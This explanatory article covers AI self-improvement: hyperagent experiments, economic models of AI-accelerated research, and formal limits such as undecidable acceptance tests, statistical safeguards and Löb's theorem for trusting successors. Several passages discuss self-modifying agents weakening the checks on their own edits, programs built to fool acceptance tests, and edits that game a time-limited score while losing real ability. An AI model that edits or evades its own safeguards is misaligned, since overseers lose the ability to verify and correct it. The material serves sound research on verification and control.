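The researchers also ran the system on two other tasks at once. In one, the agents read papers on AI and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted them. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking, but were tested on writing rewards that made a four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median result on unseen test tasks across five runs of 100 rounds each.

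| System | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its fixed prompt adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, always using the first meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 71% | 0.372 |
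| Existing solution, not self-improving | 63% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. A coin toss would be right about half the time, but the first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the rise to 71 per cent came from learning how to submit an answer. A fairer comparison is with the 63 per cent scored by an existing AI reviewer, which falls within the complete system's interval of 59 to 75 per cent. The system did not do significantly better than the hand-adapted version on either task.

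The robot test shows more clearly what the agents learned. Rewarding the robot directly for height makes it stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To score higher, the robot has to jump, so a good reward must encourage it to crouch first. The complete system nearly always produced rewards that led to jumping, while the hand-adapted version often got no further than rewards that made the robot stand.

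The archive also mattered because it let the system go back to an earlier agent. Without it, each new agent replaced the last one, so a bad edit could ruin everything that followed. When choosing from the archive, the system favoured agents with high scores and few descendants. Suppose the three best agents average 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and already has four descendants gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no descendants gets a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it next.

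### Did the agents learn how to improve?

Some of the agents' changes affected how they made later changes. They wrote code to record each version's scores and kept notes on what had worked. One agent's code checked whether its predictions were lopsided. The agent had been accepting 99 per cent of papers and was right 49 per cent of the time. After it corrected the imbalance, its accuracy rose to 63 per cent.

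Corrections could also go too far. One version of the reviewer rejected too many papers, and a later version, meant to be fairer, accepted 94 per cent of them. In its notes, the agent attributed this to the words "fair" and "recognize" in the prompt. That was a guess, but the notes made it available to later versions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether any of this carried over to a new subject by having the agents grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither from earlier runs. During the test, the meta agent had 50 rounds to improve the task agent but could not change itself.

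| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 percentage points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The five runs that transferred only this part gained between 55 and 66 points in a field where the meta agents had no practice. This is the best evidence in the study that the agents had improved their way of improving. By contrast, people who learned to solve the bat-and-ball problem did no better on unrelated puzzles.

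However, the first grading agent also scored zero because of its output format. An experienced meta agent might have known to fix the format first, which would raise the score a lot without making the agent much better at judging mathematics. When the whole system ran for 200 rounds, agents that started with the earlier experience reached 64 per cent, against 61 per cent for those that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have helped agents improve faster at first, but there is little evidence that it raised their final scores.

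Starting from a competent grader avoids the problem with the format. Zhang and colleagues combined an existing grader with an experienced meta agent, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. The new version was better at recognising partly correct solutions and slightly worse at recognising perfect ones. The gain of four points is useful but much smaller than 62 points.

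### What stayed fixed

The hyperagents could not change their language models, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in all the experiments except Polyglot, which used an older Claude model. Every new idea for improving an agent therefore came from a model whose weights did not change, so by Yudkowsky's standard the agents were improving their methods but not the part that thought them up.

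In the main experiments, the agents also could not change the rule for choosing which agent to develop next. Zhang and colleagues tried letting the agents edit this rule, starting from random choice, and within a few rounds the agents reinvented well-known search strategies. The average score on paper review and robotics was 42.8 per cent when the choice stayed random, 49.1 per cent when the agents could change the rule, and 53.2 per cent with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

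Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They compared systems by number of rounds, but agents could use more or less computation in each round, so some of the gains may have come from extra computation.

EURISKO also made progress and then stopped. The hyperagents, with forty years of better technology, got much further, which suggests that the quality of the searcher matters. Their plateau could mean that little remained to find in the scaffold, or that a fixed model could not find what remained. Running the same experiment with a series of stronger models would help distinguish these explanations.

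### Feedback in AI research

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, and in this case the underlying model does change. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They wrote a paper with seven other economists on when this feedback would make progress speed up even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same.

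Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The resulting models help researchers find further improvements, but these may also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare these effects using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency, counting all the feedback, raises the rate of further improvement by less than 1 per cent, percentage growth slows. If the rate rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, percentage growth accelerates. The power p in the earlier equations plays the same role as this elasticity.

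To apply this to real data, they multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is more than 1. The first is the return to research, which compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set it at 1. The second is the gain in capability from greater efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort, so the product passes 1 if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

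The actual figure may be about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and sixteen increases of 9 per cent multiply to about 4. The product is then roughly 0.56. In this simple model, each improvement eventually leads to another 0.56 times as large. Including the first, these improvements add up to about 2.3 times the original gain, so the feedback is substantial but not self-sustaining.

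*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It points out that progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Companies have also been buying far more chips, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

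### How far to trust the estimate

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is based on people's estimates of their own productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also refers to human tasks, while research also needs computers for experiments. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9 per cent.

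But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to 4 times. Then each of the last six would have increased productivity by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing.

The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, that would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7 per cent, so even 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return is lower and the threshold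 higher. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but we cannot use it to say with any confidence which side of the threshold the companies are on.

Cunningham and colleagues also report other evidence from the companies that suggests AI is helping more. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a crude measure of progress. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Models also tend to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

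If AI helps with only some parts of research, acceleration may not last. Suppose AI can reduce only half the cost of training a model. If it makes that half a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to the same half would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until another part of the process limits it. The limit might be a shortage of data, of computers for experiments, or of human judgement about which ideas are worth testing.

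AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a business plan is wise or a theory of history is right. In that case, AI research might accelerate while the rest of the economy changes little.

Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note on it that none of the evidence for these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. Companies could measure this by randomly assigning research teams either a new model or the previous one and comparing how much each group achieves.

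## Limits that remain when every part can be rewritten

The hyperagents could not change their language models, their tasks or the scoring. Suppose an agent could rewrite all of these and every other part of its software, including its procedure for improving itself. Mathematical results would still limit which problems it could solve, what it could learn from limited evidence, how well it could test its own changes and how far it could trust its successor. Each result rests on particular assumptions, and some leave far more room for improvement than they seem to.

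### Problems that no rewriting can solve

There are yes-or-no problems that no computer can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program gets this right every time. That includes an agent that rewrites itself over and over, even if it ends up quite unlike the program it started as.

Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent cannot, by rewriting itself, solve a problem that no ordinary program could solve. The proof relies on universal simulation. An ordinary computer can run the first version of the agent, carry out whatever edit it makes, run the edited version, and so on. A later version may propose or judge edits in a new way, but that is only more code, which the computer can also run. The same is true of a part that improves the improver, and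 of another that improves that part. If the agent eventually gives the right answer to every case of some problem, then a program that starts the agent and waits for its answer also solves the problem, so an ordinary program could have solved it from the beginning.

Lu assumes that a computer could carry out every step, including the choice of which version to use. This matters because, for any single program, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. Someone who always gave the agent the right one would make it appear to solve the halting problem, even though that person had done the hard part by choosing.

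The limit also depends on the information an agent can consult. If it gains access to a new database or a teacher, it may be able to answer more questions without any change to its code. Rewriting cannot supply information that is missing altogether. If a person privately chooses "yes" or "no" and leaves no trace of the choice, the agent cannot be sure of giving the right answer, however clever it becomes, but one truthful message from the person would be enough.

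Lu's theorem leaves a great deal of room for practical improvement and does not rule out fast self-improvement or a very capable agent, because the class of solvable problems does not depend on speed. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited time and memory, could solve every problem that the best AI built from ordinary chips could solve. An agent could cut the time for a task from a million years to a minute, or keep storing answers so that it could answer more and more questions immediately, and still solve only problems in that class.

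### Three tests and two rules

Even when a problem is solvable, an agent has to know when it has found the solution. In Lu's example, a learner tries to work out a teacher's rule by asking about whole numbers. In binary, the last three digits of a number stand for fours, twos and ones, so 6 is 110 (a four and a two). The learner knows that the rule is one of eight, all of which depend only on these digits. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes, which is consistent with two of the eight rules.

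| Number | Last three binary digits | Yes if the twos and ones digits differ | Yes if the fours digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | No | No |
| 5 | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 001 | Yes | No |

The learner has passed three different tests and may still have the wrong rule. The tests on 3 and 5 cut the eight possible rules to four and then to two. The test on 6 ruled out neither of those two, because under all eight rules the answer for 6 is yes exactly when the answers for 3 and 5 differ. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, only one rule would have remained, and the learner could have answered correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

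That guarantee depends on knowing the eight possible rules in advance. Lu proves that no general procedure can find a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. Suppose one candidate always answers no. The other, given a number t, answers yes if a certain third program stops within t steps, and no otherwise. The two candidates give different answers for some t only if the third program eventually stops. A procedure that always found enough tests to tell such candidates apart would therefore solve the halting problem, since one could run the second candidate on those tests and see whether it ever answered yes. For many particular pairs of programs, though, it is easy to find a test that separates them.

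Lu also ran small experiments in which a program revised its own list of questions. It kept a revision if the new list settled more answers early on a sample of inputs. At first it accepted revisions that scored better on the sample but settled no more answers early across the full range of inputs. Revising became useful when the common inputs changed. In the larger version of the experiment, the revised lists settled an average of 49.7 per cent of answers before the questioning was complete, compared with 9.4 per cent for a list that stayed the same. A simple fixed rule for choosing questions from the current sample reached 53.2 per cent with far less computation.

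### Edits that pass by luck

An agent that tests many edits on limited data will accept some that only appear to help. If a useless edit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 independent useless edits will pass. The agent may then build on that edit and test 50 more. Preregistration addresses the same problem when a researcher measures several outcomes, but a self-improving agent can produce new candidates to test much faster than a researcher can.

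A stricter test helps until too many edits are tried. If a useless edit passes only once in 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of 50 useless edits passes is about 5 per cent. With 5,000, it is over 99 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores may show some of this effect, since they rose more on the exercises used in training than on the full benchmark. It may also have learned things useful only for the training exercises.

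In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that changes itself is still guaranteed to learn from examples. They use a standard guarantee from learning theory, which says that a learner given enough examples will very probably find a rule almost as good as the best one available to it. This must hold whatever process produces the examples, and the number needed must not depend on that process.

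Whether this guarantee holds depends on the capacity of the set of rules, which Wang and colleagues measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which some rule in the set fits each possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Suppose the examples are points on a line, and each rule draws a curve over the line and answers yes wherever the curve is above zero. If the curve must be straight, the rules can fit any labels on two points, but not "yes, no, yes" on three. A curve with one bend (a quadratic) can fit any labels on three points, and a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20. An agent using polynomials of degree 19 could therefore fit 20 examples perfectly even if their labels came from coin tosses.

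Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. If their capacity is finite, then with enough data every reachable rule's score on the data will be close to its true score, so the agent can safely choose the rule with the best score. If it is infinite, then for any number m of examples there are 2m points that the reachable rules can label in every possible way. If the labels are random, an agent that has seen m of these points knows nothing about the labels of the rest. On average it will be wrong on half of the points it has not seen, and so on at least a quarter of all of them, even though one reachable rule is perfect.

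Limiting the flexibility of each version separately is not enough. An agent could move among versions that each contain a single rule, and so have no flexibility, but together contain every possible rule. By choosing the version that best fits the data, it would be choosing from all of those rules.

### A margin and a cap

To keep a self-improving agent within these limits, Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if the new version stays within a set of rules whose capacity has a fixed cap and beats the old version by a sufficient margin on separate validation data.

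Suppose there is enough validation data that, for every rule in the set, the measured error rate is very probably within 3 percentage points of the true one. The measured difference between an old version and a new one can then be off by up to 6 points, because the two errors can add up. If the agent accepts only edits that look at least 7 points better, each accepted edit will reduce the true error rate by at least 1 point. An agent that starts with a true error rate of 30 per cent, in a set whose best rule has a rate of 10 per cent, can therefore accept at most 20 edits. Halving the 3-point margin would take about four times as much validation data.

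The agent can reuse the validation data repeatedly because the 3-point bound covers every rule in the set at once. But someone has to fix the set, the cap and the margin before looking at that data, and the agent must be unable to weaken the two conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can edit the part that enforces these conditions, something else has to guard that part, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. Their safeguard therefore brings back a protected level. Lu's learner has one too, since it can change how it chooses questions but not the check on whether a question is informative.

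The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Any physical agent has bounded capacity, because a program with b bits of code and memory has at most 2ᵇ versions, and 2ᵇ rules can fit every pattern of labels on at most b examples. For one gigabyte, however, b is eight billion, so the worst-case guarantee may require far more data than the agent has. But modern neural networks often learn well from much less data than worst-case theory suggests. The guarantee has to hold for any source of examples, whereas real data usually has some structure.

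Wang and colleagues also prove that a self-improving agent can keep enlarging its capacity until the guarantee fails. The proof assumes that the agent is rewarded for capacity itself and can always find an edit that adds more. Both assumptions may be false for a real agent. Their main results also assume that examples come independently from an unchanging source, which is unlikely to be true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

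### A test that cannot be perfect

Unlimited data would remove the problem of luck, but the agent would still need an acceptance test to decide whether to adopt each proposed change. Ideally, the test would accept every improvement and reject every other change. Either goal is easy to meet alone, by accepting everything or by rejecting everything.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic test can do both for all programs if it always reaches a decision. They use a very simple score. A program gets 1 if it prints 1 and then stops, and 0 if it does anything else. Suppose that the current program prints 0, and someone proposes replacing it with a program that follows these instructions:

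1. Run the acceptance test on this program.
2. If the test accepts it, print 0.
3. If the test rejects it, print 1.

If the test accepts the new program, the program prints 0 and is no improvement. If the test rejects it, the program prints 1 and would have been an improvement, so the test is wrong either way. A program can contain instructions about itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can use their own code.

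Moser and colleagues also show that even a test that doesn't have to judge every candidate can't always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one. They construct a list whose first program prints 0 if the test chooses it and 1 if the test does not. Every other program on the list is a copy of the current one. If the test chooses the first program, that program is no better than the current one. If it chooses another or none, it misses the only improvement.

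Adding randomness to the test does not avoid this limit. If a randomised test always finished and was right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, a computer could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more likely decision. That would be a perfect test without randomness, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for an agent to write a program that the test gets wrong, but such a program still exists. An agent might also learn to predict the test from the test's past decisions.

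The theorem does not cover tests that consult a person, because Moser and colleagues do not treat a person as a computer program. A person could still misjudge a change, since a program that could predict that person's decision could set the same trap.

### Time limits and what they hide

The trap depends on having unlimited time. Suppose instead that the test considers 100 proposals, runs each for at most a million steps, and gives a score of 1 only to programs that print 1 within that time. The test can simply run them all and choose one that beats the current program. To set the trap, a program would have to run the entire test, which includes running that same program for up to a million steps. It could not do this and still print anything within a million steps. It therefore scores 0, and the test is right to reject it. (The test also needs a limit on how long it waits for each proposal.)

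Under these conditions, the test accepts every change on the list that would raise the time-limited score, and no others. Practical systems usually have such limits anyway. The hyperagents, for example, ran for a fixed number of rounds. But a program that scores higher under a time limit may not really be better. Moser and colleagues illustrate this with a series of programs, shown here for ten tasks.

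| Version | Solves quickly | Solves, but too slowly for the test | Fails | Score on the test | Tasks it can really solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Fourth | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Sixth | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version does one task faster but can no longer do another. Every change passes the test, and the score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks the program can solve falls from 10 to 5. None of the programs refers to the test or is designed to trick it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. If only quick answers are useful, however, the last version is the best, and the time-limited score measured the right thing.

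Moser and colleagues' theorem concerns a test that must work for every possible program, but programmers often prove useful facts about particular programs. An agent could also make only edits whose effects it can check, or only those that come with a proof. Requiring a proof would prevent every bad change but also rule out some good ones.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a formal description of its goal, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment. Part of the program searches systematically for proofs. When it proves that a rewrite would be useful for the goal, the machine makes it. The machine can replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

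A machine that accepted every small improvement might get stuck with a program that no small change can improve, even though much better programs exist. Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that making a rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a different one, not just that the rewrite is better than the current program. For this reason, Schmidhuber describes such rewrites as globally optimal in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007).

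The machine's optimality is relative to what it can prove from its axioms. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Bill Hibbard similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities and are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The machine will also miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues point out that any test that demands a proof in a fixed system must miss infinitely many. Under their score, a program that prints 1 is better than one that runs for ever without printing anything. Proving the improvement requires proving that the old program will never print 1, and no sound proof system can settle every question of that kind. A person might still guess correctly that the change would help, or find out by trying it, as the Darwin Gödel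 Machine does.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that demands proofs faces another difficulty when it wants to build a successor that also relies on proofs. It wants to know that whatever the successor proves will be true, but a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 makes this hard to establish.

Let S be a formal system that can prove facts about whole numbers, and let □p mean that S can prove p. Löb's theorem is

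□(□p → p) → □p

In words, if S can prove "if S proves p, then p is true", then S can prove p. Andrew Critch explains why this is strange in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), using the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved or disproved. It seems safe to say that if S proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But if S could prove that statement, it could also prove the conjecture itself, even if the conjecture were false.

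The proof uses a sentence about itself. Call it L, and let it mean "if S proves L, then p".

1. Suppose that S proves L. It can then also prove that it has done so. Putting the two together, it proves p.
2. S can follow the argument in step 1, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves p".
3. We are assuming that S proves "if S proves p, then p". Combined with step 2, this gives "if S proves L, then p".
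4. That sentence is L, so S has now proved L. By step 1, it proves p.

A consistent system can therefore prove "if this system proves p, then p is true" only when it can also prove p. So it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system S that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

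The agent can't expect to check its successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, it would have little need for a successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, a computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it searched possible continuations for ones that led to a win. An agent needs similarly general reasons to trust a successor that reasons better than it does.

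An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor must then choose a still weaker system for its own successor. If an agent starts ten levels above the weakest acceptable system, it can approve a chain of only ten successors. Each agent can prove less than the one that built it, which is a strange result for a method of self-improvement.

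The successor may reason perfectly despite the obstacle, just as a person's eyes may be accurate even though any argument for trusting them is epistemically circular. But the agent's rule still forbids it to build a successor it cannot vouch for.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the steady loss of proving power from one agent to the next. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each construction gives an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify building the next and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. Weaver proposes another approach, in which agents reason about what they are entitled to assert.

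Making trust easier can cause the opposite problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It trusts its successor to make sure of this, so it leaves the button alone. If every successor in an endless series reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. A good theory of trust has to let agents approve safe successors without allowing this reasoning.

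Researchers call an agent's design "tiling" if it repeats from one agent to the next. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Nate Soares describes his proof with Fallenstein that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. He then shows that this works in environments described by a certain kind of causal graph, a diagram of what affects what.

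Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle, even though limiting time made the acceptance test workable. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to proofs of limited length. This version can also be used to show that some programs will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If the length limit is large enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate, although one might expect each to wait for the other and fail.

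One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three common assumptions and the ability to form self-referential sentences. The assumptions are that when the system proves something, it can prove that it has done so, that it can combine its proofs in the usual way, and that it applies the first assumption to its own reasoning. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief make these assumptions and become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem.

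The obstacle from Löb's theorem matters much less for agents that don't need certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could build a successor because it expected good results, without proving that the successor would never make a mistake. Avoiding the obstacle does not by itself show that an agent would want to keep its design, so Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which it would have no reason to rewrite itself.

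Research on agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face assumes that the world rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they think. Otherwise, someone could pay an agent to change its design. Agents that choose one action at a time must also be free of certain coordination problems. Suppose such an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and is told that it must choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on the other occasion, green is worth 10(1 − r) dollars and red is worth 5r. It will press red if r is more than two-thirds, although pressing green twice would earn it twice as much as pressing red twice.

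An agent that foresaw this might prefer to become one that plans both choices together. Demski and colleagues first prove that their agent would not want to change by assuming that it never faces such a problem. They are dissatisfied with this proof because the agent trusts itself based on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They then try more limited assumptions, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.
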